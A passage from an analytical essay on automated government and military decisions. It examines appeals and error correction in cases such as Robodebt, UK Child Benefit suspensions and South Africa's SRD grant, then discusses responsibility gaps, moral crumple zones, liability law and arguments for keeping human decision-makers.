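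- Reasons specific enough to answer. She can respond to "We have no record of your return from Spain on 12 August", but not to "You do not meet the criteria".
- Access to the data, because the record may be out of date or belong to someone else.
- Help from an adviser or official, especially if she is ill or has no internet connection.
- A reviewer who will look at new evidence and can change the outcome.
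- Protection while she waits, such as continued payments.

People can drop out at each of the six steps. If 1,000 people are wrongly refused a benefit and 80% of those who reach each step get past it, only 262 will have the mistake corrected. Perfecting one step would raise that to 328, so an office that writes excellent letters but improves nothing else would still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected. The GDPR's right to contest a solely automated decision covers some of these steps, but it doesn't require an agency to keep paying someone while they contest the decision.

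### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at almost every stage. To find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits, the government compared the earnings recipients had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with those their employers had reported to the tax office.

A mismatch was a reasonable ground for asking a question. But the tax office had yearly totals, while a person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight. Where Centrelink lacked fortnightly figures, the scheme used income averaging, which spread the total evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole year.

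Suppose a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of a year, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000 in total. Under a simplified rule, the benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | After averaging |
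|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a debt of $5,850 for someone who owes nothing. The method is accurate for people with steady earnings, but people who move on and off benefits often have casual or seasonal work.

Before the scheme, Centrelink staff investigated mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for pay records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. In 2016 the government automated most of this work, and Centrelink was soon sending as many as 20,000 letters a week.

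The change also moved the burden of proof to the claimant, who now had to go online and enter her pay for each fortnight, sometimes from payslips several years old. Centrelink had previously advised people to keep payslips for only six months. If she didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the system used the average. Some people had moved and never saw the letter. Deanna Amato, who later challenged her debt in court, learned of it when the government took her tax refund.

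Some claimants got a proper appeal. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal his rulings, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants couldn't easily use them. Centrelink kept averaging for more than two years, until November 2019, when the government conceded in Amato's case that her debt was unlawful. An appeal that cancels a debt protects only that claimant unless someone also checks other debts for the same fault.

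The government had by then demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million of it. (TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* describes the whole A$1.76 billion as recovered.)

In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that it had caused at least three known suicides. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't comply with the law. The commission recommended that agencies using automated decisions explain them in plain language, give people a clear route to a review and let independent experts examine the rules.

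Compensation came slowly. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay more than A$720 million, drop about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation to 400,000 people, an average of A$280 each. The claimants went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World reports that this would bring the total cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion.

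### Child benefit stopped on travel records

In the UK, parents can lose Child Benefit if they spend more than eight weeks abroad, or 12 in exceptional circumstances, according to IBTimes UK's *HMRC Child Benefits Crackdown Backfires*. The tax authority, HMRC, pays the benefit to around 6.9 million families. From August 2025 it compared their claims with Home Office travel records and suspended payments to families who appeared to have left and not returned. It opened 23,794 enquiries before pausing in October, according to the National Audit Office's investigation *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

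The travel records were incomplete. Polish Express, drawing on the Guardian's reporting, describes one parent who missed a flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at check-in, and another who had gone abroad to collect her husband's remains. Some families in Northern Ireland had flown out from Belfast and come home through Dublin.

HMRC's early figures greatly understated the problem:

| Date of count | Families confirmed as entitled | Share of the 23,794 |
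|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 3,673 | 15% |
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 | 63% |
| 2026, reported by the Guardian | 17,048 | 72% |
| April 2026 | About 14,000 | 59% |

The first figure comes from a letter that HMRC sent to MPs, reported in The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*. A minister gave the second in a parliamentary answer, according to Laleye (2025), in *HMRC warning*. The last, from the NAO's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, is oddly lower than the two before it, possibly because HMRC counted differently. On any of the last three figures, most of the families were entitled to the money. In the Guardian's count, HMRC had found just over 1,100 ineligible, and more than 5,500 cases were still open.

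Most of the harm arose because HMRC stopped payments before asking parents to show, on a form with 70 questions, that they still lived in the country. One MP, quoted in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry*, said that families had to "prove their innocence". By February 2026, HMRC had handled over 22,500 calls from claimants, nearly one for every enquiry.

HMRC apologised. According to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, it now writes to families before stopping their Child Benefit and gives them a month to confirm that they still live in the UK. HMRC also promised a shorter form.

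The extra month costs very little. Child Benefit for one child was then about £26 a week, or £113 a month. Even if all the families HMRC hadn't confirmed as entitled by April 2026 were ineligible, paying them for one more month would have cost about £1.1 million at that rate.

HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had first assumed for the year, but it still expects a return of £14 for every £1 spent. The NAO concluded that HMRC had struck the wrong balance between catching fraud and managing the effects on claimants, though it doesn't want HMRC to give up on new methods. The savings figure is also questionable. If it came only from the 1,100 or so families in the Guardian's count, each would account for about £54,000, or 40 years of Child Benefit for one child. Unless HMRC later found many more ineligible families, the estimate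 probably includes people who hadn't proved their entitlement, such as parents who gave up on the form.

### An appeal that repeats the same check

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who can't support themselves. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, and around 8 million people receive it. Since 2022, people have had to apply online. Computers compare each application with government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and check how much money has gone into the applicant's bank account that month. Anyone who received more than R624 is refused.

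Both checks can easily go wrong. The databases list people as employed or studying long after they have stopped. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that the bank check counts any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant is holding for someone else. Researchers estimated in 2021 that out-of-date employment data could lead the system to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

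An applicant couldn't correct this by appealing. The regulations barred her from submitting anything she hadn't included with her application, and the application form had no place for extra documents. The tribunal consulted the same kinds of records that had led to the refusal, so if she had lost her job, it could still find her listed as employed.

In January 2025 a High Court judge ruled against the government in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). He found the database and bank checks unfair and unreasonable, and held that the online-only rule shut out people without smartphones or internet access. The government had argued that applicants should keep their details up to date in its databases, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government. The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow.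 Twala allowed new evidence by deleting the word "not" from the rule that an applicant "may not" submit it.

The government challenged the ruling, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The campaigners' lawyer told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them, which he called a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Nearly all the refusals may have been right, but the failure rate is weak evidence of this, because a tribunal that looks at the same records and no new evidence will repeat most of the original mistakes.

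The government's lawyers replied that the online system lets the government reach 15 million people a month, which its staff could never do by hand. They also said applicants learn why they were refused and can correct the relevant database. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that one judge questioned whether "people without the means to even buy a cellphone" should have to apply online.

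The government is right that it can't review every application by hand. At five minutes each, 15 million applications would take 1.25 million hours a month, the work of more than 8,000 full-time staff. But a million appeals would take about 83,000 hours, or around 560 staff. That is still expensive, and five minutes isn't long for a review, but the total number of applications doesn't rule out manual review for people who appeal.

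Appeals are also slow. Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?* says applicants must file a separate appeal for each month they are refused, and that each appeal can take 60 to 90 days. An applicant may have to file two more appeals before she hears about the first. If the tribunal turns her down, her next step is to ask the High Court to review the refusal of a R370 grant.

As of late November 2026, the Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled. The social development department says it can't finish its plan for a permanent income support scheme until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government has extended the current grant until March 2028.

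### What insurance appeals can measure

Few American patients appeal when a health insurer refuses them, but those who do often succeed. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for prior authorisation, or 6.4%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. In plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces, patients appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims from in-network doctors and hospitals, and insurers reversed their decisions in 44% of those appeals.

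People who appeal Medicare Advantage refusals aren't a random sample, because they are more likely to have a strong case, a determined doctor or an expensive treatment at stake. The reversal of about 82% of appealed refusals therefore doesn't show that 82% of all refusals are wrong. The families suing over nH Predict made a similar inference when they alleged a 90% error rate based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed.

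Out of 1,000 refusals at the 2023 rates, patients would appeal 117 and win about 96. Nobody would re-examine the other 883. Based on these figures alone, the insurers' error rate could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all 883 were right, to 97.9%, if all were wrong.

Even that range is reliable only if every successful appeal overturned a mistake and every failed one challenged a correct decision. An insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing test result, and the refusal may have been reasonable without it. It can also wrongly reject an appeal.

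A random sample gives a much better estimate of how many refusals are wrong. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general published a review of 250 prior authorisation refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in June 2019. Doctors and coding experts found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 82%, though the share may have changed since. Even at that rate, about 416,000 of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023 would have been wrong, which is more than the total number of appeals.

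Appeals are still useful for finding out what kinds of mistakes an insurer makes. If most successful appeals concern rehabilitation after a stroke, for example, the insurer should recheck its other refusals of that treatment, including those that nobody appealed. A patient who needs care quickly can ask a Medicare Advantage plan for an appeal decision within 72 hours, but she usually goes without the treatment while she waits. A hospital can't always make up for weeks of missed rehabilitation.

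### What replaces an appeal in war

People an army is about to attack can't appeal the decision, so others have to look for mistakes on their behalf. Before a planned strike, they can check a list of protected sites, watch the target for signs of civilian life and estimate how many bystanders the weapon would harm. Afterwards, the military can investigate, acknowledge what it did and pay the survivors.

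A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how these substitutes can fail. American forces followed a white car for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, and admitted its mistake after journalists reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security camera footage and interviews with his colleagues. AI had no known part in the decision, but any army that uses AI to nominate targets will depend on the same safeguards.

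The US Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law of war, but concluded that the strike team had interpreted what it saw to fit what it expected. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the case for an attack. This is probably the closest a target can get to an appeal, provided these people see the original images and can stop the strike.

Survivors of other strikes rarely get that much press attention. They may need to establish the date and place of the attack and which country carried it out, and they can't see the intelligence behind it. Even if they reach the military, its investigators may not believe them, as the survivor of the Barisha raid found.

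Payment is discretionary even when the US military accepts that it killed a civilian. American law generally excludes combat harm from its foreign claims system, but the Pentagon can make *ex gratia* payments, which express condolence without admitting legal liability. Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for these payments, though the Pentagon made none in 2020.

The Pentagon adopted a broader plan in 2022, after the Kabul strike and reporting on other civilian deaths. It promised better information about civilians before an attack, a standard process for investigating reports of harm, and more consistent responses to survivors, including acknowledgement and payment. In 2025 the department moved to cut back the offices responsible for this work, according to press reports. That would leave fewer staff to check survivors' accounts against the military's records, while software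 was helping commanders attack more targets each day.

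## Who is responsible when an overseen decision does harm

Compensation doesn't settle who was at fault. An overseen decision has many contributors, including the company that built the system, the officials who bought it, the managers who set the workload and the reviewer who approved the output. Some philosophers argue that when certain machines do harm, none of these people can fairly be blamed.

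### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is fairly responsible. The argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. Somebody has this control over an ordinary machine, because its behaviour is predictable. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
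3. A machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions.
5. So nobody is fairly responsible for the harm those actions cause.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers, which a programmer can't read like lines of code. If it learns by trial and error during use, mistakes are part of how it works. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower keeps an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting.

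Matthias considered human review and rejected it as a general solution. One example is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for the result, but the system is meant for places that have no such expert. In Matthias's view, supervision also fails when the machine works too fast for anyone to follow or has information that the operator lacks.

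Matthias's argument fits many current systems poorly. Robodebt applied a fixed rule and did not learn from data. Where an agency does use a model that learns, it can test the model if it stays the same between updates. Matthias is right that a good success rate doesn't guarantee a right answer in any one case. But an agency that knows its model's error rate can foresee roughly how many errors to expect, even if it can't say who will suffer them. It chose to take that risk, so it is responsible for how well it prepared for the errors.

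Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow's starting point is that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people without this treats them "like vermin". Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. There are three candidates for the blame:

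- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more it acts on its own experience, the less they determine what it does, much as parents don't determine what their adult children do.
- The commander would be responsible for an artillery shell that landed off target, because she accepted that risk when she ordered the shot. But this weapon chose its target itself, so she would take the blame for a choice she didn't make.
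- The machine can't take the blame because punishment requires the capacity to suffer.

Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster and enemies jam communications. A version of the problem remains even when a person makes the final decision. Sparrow's example is a fighter pilot whose screen shows icons that an AI has labelled as friend or foe. An analyst looking at a building on Maven's map is in much the same position.

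### Responsibility for using the system

Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders can be responsible for the harm an autonomous weapon does because they are in command, and rejects the assumption that they have no control over whether it does harm. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that in almost every case some person is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for its consequences.

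Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but can't bear full moral responsibility for it. The comparison also supports Sparrow's critics. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight. Prosecutors didn't have to show that he controlled each child's shots, because using the children was the crime. A commander who uses a weapon without knowing how it behaves could similarly be responsible for using it, though recklessly taking a risk is a different wrong from murder.

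Responsibility can also be shared. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide it. Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, adds that armed forces distinguish between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and could apply the same distinctions to the people who design, buy and test AI. An engineer who followed the proper procedures would then bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known fault. This approach seems right, but it works only if investigators look beyond the officer who approved the strike.

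*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone in a prestigious office accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Consent would make the arrangement fairer to the office-holder, but it would protect civilians only if the office-holder could also restrict or withdraw the weapon. Without that power, the job would come close to being paid to take the blame for harm one couldn't prevent.

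Responsibility gaps aren't unique to AI. A patient may die after a pharmacist, a nurse and a manager each make a small mistake, none of them fatal alone. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and that societies spread their cost through taxes and insurance. AI makes the problem bigger, but not much different in kind, by adding more contributors and making their contributions harder to see. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests that corporate power is now at least as large an obstacle as the unpredictability of AI.

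*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) argues that the people who decide on force must remain responsible, but that a commander may also do wrong by refusing a tool that could reasonably reduce civilian harm.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also be too quick to blame someone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest person absorbs the blame and protects the technology, despite having had little control over it.

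In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators shut off its emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter that clogged that night.

Certification rules can have the same effect. Elish describes such rules in discussing Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is at fault. The same could happen in a hospital if the manual for a scan-reading tool required radiologists to confirm every output. Anything the tool missed would then count as the radiologist's mistake.

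Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it hadn't delivered the dose. The technicians couldn't have known, and investigators traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects operators to become moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. A strike on a school fits that description better than thousands of small errors in benefit payments.

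In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver was looking down, and investigators concluded that she had been distracted by her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame, but that doesn't reduce Uber's blame for its own decisions.

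Gaube and colleagues call it most critical when poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

### When oversight protects the institution

Green argues that oversight policies encourage this misplaced blame. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely.

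Green objects first that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies promise, and second that the promise makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing offenders, provided they used their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence. If it does change sentences, the court was relying on judges to correct the score's errors, although evidence suggests that judges often override such scores in harmful ways.

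Oversight can also move blame from leaders to frontline staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A more careful detective might well have prevented this arrest, but the detective hadn't chosen the software. In 2024 the city settled the man's lawsuit and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on facial recognition alone.

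Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person at the end of a military targeting process may be "ornamental", and that focusing on that person diverts attention from earlier stages, such as the preparation of data.

Green's first objection now looks too sweeping, because the Colorado trial suggests that people with useful information of their own can use an algorithm well. But the objection about blame would apply even if reviewers caught most errors, because an agency could still use their signatures to avoid questions about why it bought the system.

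### Why it still helps to name someone

A named decision-maker can be useful even if she isn't to blame. Matthias notes that responsibility can mean being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked, as well as deserving blame or praise. When a caseworker signs a refusal, the claimant knows whom to challenge, and the caseworker can have a duty to give reasons and to reconsider even if the model's output misled her.

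In Australia, a tax official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement of a man's tax debt. He paid, and the tax office then asked for more. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a federal court ruled two to one that the man couldn't hold the office to the letter. It wasn't a binding decision, because no official had concluded that the lump sum would settle the debt.

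This is a strong argument for naming someone, but not for naming only the reviewer. She can explain why she refused a claim, but usually not why the agency chose the model, set its threshold where it did or gave her two minutes per case. An agency could therefore record the names of both the person who decided the case and the senior official who approved the system. The claimant would still have someone to challenge, and the senior official would find it harder to blame the reviewer for the system's design.

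### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control, which is control strong enough to keep people responsible for the outcome.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. If there is a good reason not to act, the outcome should change.
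- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who was in a position to understand what the system could do and to accept responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every case, and a person's approval doesn't guarantee that a system, including the staff and procedures around the software, meets either one.

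Robodebt failed the tracking condition. The only good reason to demand money from someone was that they owed it, and income averaging often couldn't show whether they did. Whether the scheme met the tracing condition is less clear. Frontline staff hadn't designed the method, but after the government lawyers' early warning, senior people were in a position to understand the problem. The scheme failed the people who received the letters because they couldn't reach anyone who understood it.

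In the nH Predict case, responsibility depends on allegations that UnitedHealth disputes. If managers set staff a target of staying close to the tool's forecasts, the length of care tracked the forecast instead of the patient's recovery. Tracing responsibility to a person would also be difficult, because the doctor who signed a refusal might know the patient without understanding the target, and the developers who understood the model had never heard of the patient. The managers would be the best candidates for responsibility, since they should have known that recovery times vary.

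The strike in Minab failed the tracking condition, whatever part AI played. Everyone involved would presumably have accepted that a school full of children was a reason not to fire, but the targeting process responded to an old record instead of the building's current use. The strike may also have failed the tracing condition, which requires that someone understood the system. A commander's name on the approval would only identify who authorised the strike. Investigators reportedly found that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and if so, those staff had misunderstood what it did.

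The conditions are useful for locating a failure, but they don't specify how much understanding is enough or who should pay for the harm. Courts have to decide both, and their answers differ by sector.

### Doctors and manufacturers

| Who is responsible | What a claimant or prosecutor usually has to show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Care below the professional standard, which caused the injury | Damages, often paid by an insurer or hospital |
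| Manufacturer, under EU law | A defective product that caused the injury, with no need to prove carelessness | Damages |
| Public agency | An unlawful decision | A court cancels the decision; compensation often needs a separate claim |
| Military commander | A crime by the commander's forces, the required knowledge, and a failure to act | A criminal conviction |

In English law, a doctor isn't normally negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. If an AI tool and a radiologist both miss a small bleed, and many competent radiologists would have missed it too, the patient can't recover damages from the radiologist for negligence.

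The professional standard may change as AI becomes common. Doctors could be negligent for following a tool without checking it, or for ignoring one that most of their colleagues use. Courts have decided few such cases. The mock-juror experiment by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that a radiologist who overrides a correct AI warning will find it hard to defend herself.

A patient can also sue the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale, so unpredictable learning doesn't by itself excuse the manufacturer. If the technology is so complex that the patient would have excessive difficulty proving her case, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once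 she shows that it is likely. If a defect and a doctor's mistake both contributed to the injury, the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

That last rule works against the moral crumple zone, because the manufacturer can't escape liability by blaming the careless radiologist. But manufacturers can generally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help someone whose benefit had stopped. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. In the US, courts often hold that a manufacturer has met its duty to warn patients if it adequately warned their doctor, which puts more of the burden on the doctor.

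### Public agencies

A benefits agency is responsible for acting lawfully, and a court can cancel its decision. A claimant who challenges the decision in court doesn't have to work out whether the mistake came from the caseworker, the model or the supplier. This is the simplest way around the responsibility gap, because it doesn't depend on finding a guilty person.

The English Court of Appeal applied this approach to human oversight in *Bridges* (2020). South Wales Police used live facial recognition in public places and pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this check didn't satisfy the force's legal duty to consider discrimination. The judges noted that humans also misidentify people, and that the force had never made sure the software was free from unacceptable racial or sexual bias. The same duty binds the DWP, so the department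 can't rely on its caseworkers instead of testing its models.

Public law is weaker at holding individuals to account. Under the English tort of misfeasance in public office, a claimant has to show that an official acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly exceeding her powers or not caring whether she did. Most people who approve a bad system don't act in bad faith. Taxpayers funded the compensation after Robodebt. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it couldn't penalise those who had already left.

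### Commanders and what they knew

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under her effective control. Prosecutors have to prove that she knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known, and that she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The United States and Israel haven't joined the court, though military law and other international rules contain related duties.

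Command responsibility is hard to apply to AI because it normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and software can't commit one. If an analyst honestly believes that a school is a naval building, she probably hasn't committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, so her commander has no crime of hers to answer for. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which it attributed to mistakes rather than misconduct.

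If commanders knew that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong, as the Israeli officers' account implies, they could foresee many wrongful deaths without knowing which targets were mistakes. It is unsettled whether a criminal court would treat this as intent, recklessness or an accepted risk of war. The Israeli military denies that it used the system in this way.

International law holds a state responsible for violations by its armed forces, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This partly meets Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible for every death. But an honest and reasonable mistake may not violate the law of war, and survivors rarely have a court where they can sue a foreign military.

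A test based on knowledge can also reward ignorance. A commander who orders a blind review and learns that her analysts miss half of the system's errors has to act on the result, while one who never orders the review can say she didn't know. The "should have known" standard makes that excuse harder, but prosecutors need evidence that there were warning signs. If an army keeps no record of which strikes involved AI, much of that evidence won't exist.

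## Which decisions a person should make, even if an AI is more accurate

Suppose a benefits system decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 of them wrong, while caseworkers deciding the same claims would get 600 wrong. Suppose also that a caseworker who reviews every output catches none of the 200 errors and overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98 mistakes. This is a harder case for human oversight than the Colorado trial, where the social workers had information the algorithm didn't have. If the only reason to keep the caseworker is to reduce errors, the agency should remove her. Anyone who thinks she should stay has to give another reason that justifies 98 extra mistakes, some of which would leave a family without money.

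The main answers concern dignity, discretion, answerability and the power to refuse an order.

### Dignity

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues on moral grounds that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, even if they could make them acceptably well. Before an attack, a commander has to weigh the lives of civilians against a military aim. Neither has a fixed value that a machine could look up, and weighing them is partly a way of giving those lives consideration. Asaro therefore wants a person to review every use of lethal force, even by a system that is "measurably better" than people, and suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated eviction and refusal of healthcare.

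Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, argued in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. According to a summary by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), he called this an "overriding consideration", because if it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide to kill, no level of technical competence can make it right. Human Rights Watch also argues that a machine can't understand the value of a life because it isn't alive, and that it reduces its targets to data points.

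The problem with this argument is that it seems to make much of ordinary warfare wrong too. An artillery crew can fire at map coordinates without knowing anything about the soldiers there. A person decides to fire, just as a person decides to switch on an autonomous weapon. The cases differ mostly in how much that person knows about who will die, and a commander who approves a target after 20 seconds may not know much either.

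Following the argument could also lead to more deaths. Suppose that strikes approved by people would kill 30 civilians in a campaign and autonomous strikes would kill 10. Asaro replies that a machine this good could advise a human instead of replacing one. But that avoids the problem only if the human does as well with the machine's advice as the machine does alone, and in this example she doesn't. Asaro would then have to accept 20 more deaths or give up the principle.

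*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* uses the name "Prohibitionism" for the view that using these weapons without meaningful human control violates dignity, and is therefore immoral and should be illegal. The paper's alternative leaves open whether such weapons could meet a standard of basic respect. This position is easier to defend than an absolute ban because it doesn't require telling the families of those 20 people that their relatives died for the sake of respect.

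Dignity is an even weaker reason to require a human decision in a benefits office. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that a claimant may find it humiliating to have her flaws assessed by a powerful stranger, who may be rushed or hold a grudge. A woman who has to explain why her partner left might well prefer to fill in a form. If the office wrongly refuses her money for food, the insult is mainly that she is left hungry, whether a caseworker or an AI made the decision.

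### Discretion

Discretion matters most when the data are right but the rule gives a result that the people who wrote it wouldn't have wanted. For example, a rule may stop payments to anyone who misses two appointments without calling, and a claimant may have missed both because she was in a coma. Officials can also catch errors in the data. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was corrected only because one conscientious official looked into it, though better data could have prevented it.

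Huq's reply depends on the difference between a rule and a standard. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while "drive reasonably" is a standard that allows unexpected facts to be considered. If the law lists the only facts that count, an official has no more freedom than the software. South Africa's grant rule counted any deposit as income, so a human clerk following it would also have refused someone holding money for a friend. Language models have further weakened the case for human discretion since Huq wrote, because they can read a hospital letter and recognise a good excuse that nobody put on a list.

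Giving people more discretion can also make decisions less equal. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq acknowledges that a disparity doesn't by itself show which sentences were wrong.

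Despite these objections, some decisions still require a person with the authority to make them. Whoever excuses the woman in a coma is deciding what the rule should mean, and the next claimant in her position will expect the same treatment. A model can spot the case and suggest an answer, but an official who answers to the public should settle it and, if necessary, change the rule. Very few cases are like this, so an agency can send them to an official without also asking the official to check the other 9,900 or so.

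### Answerability

Nevada planned an AI tool to help decide disputed unemployment claims, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend a decision and provide an analysis. A human referee would sign or revise the decision, and the agency would investigate any discrepancy.

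A claimant who loses should get reasons from someone who can reconsider them. The Nevada referee seems to fill this role by signing the decision, but after a five-minute review she may only be able to repeat what the tool wrote. If the claimant replies that the transcript left out half of her answer, the referee has to know the case well enough to judge whether the omission matters.

Huq observes that officials already make many decisions without giving reasons, and the people who design a system do have reasons for the goals and data they choose. But an explanation of how a model reached its answer does not help a claimant who accepts the explanation and disputes the facts, even if other software could explain the answer better than an official could.

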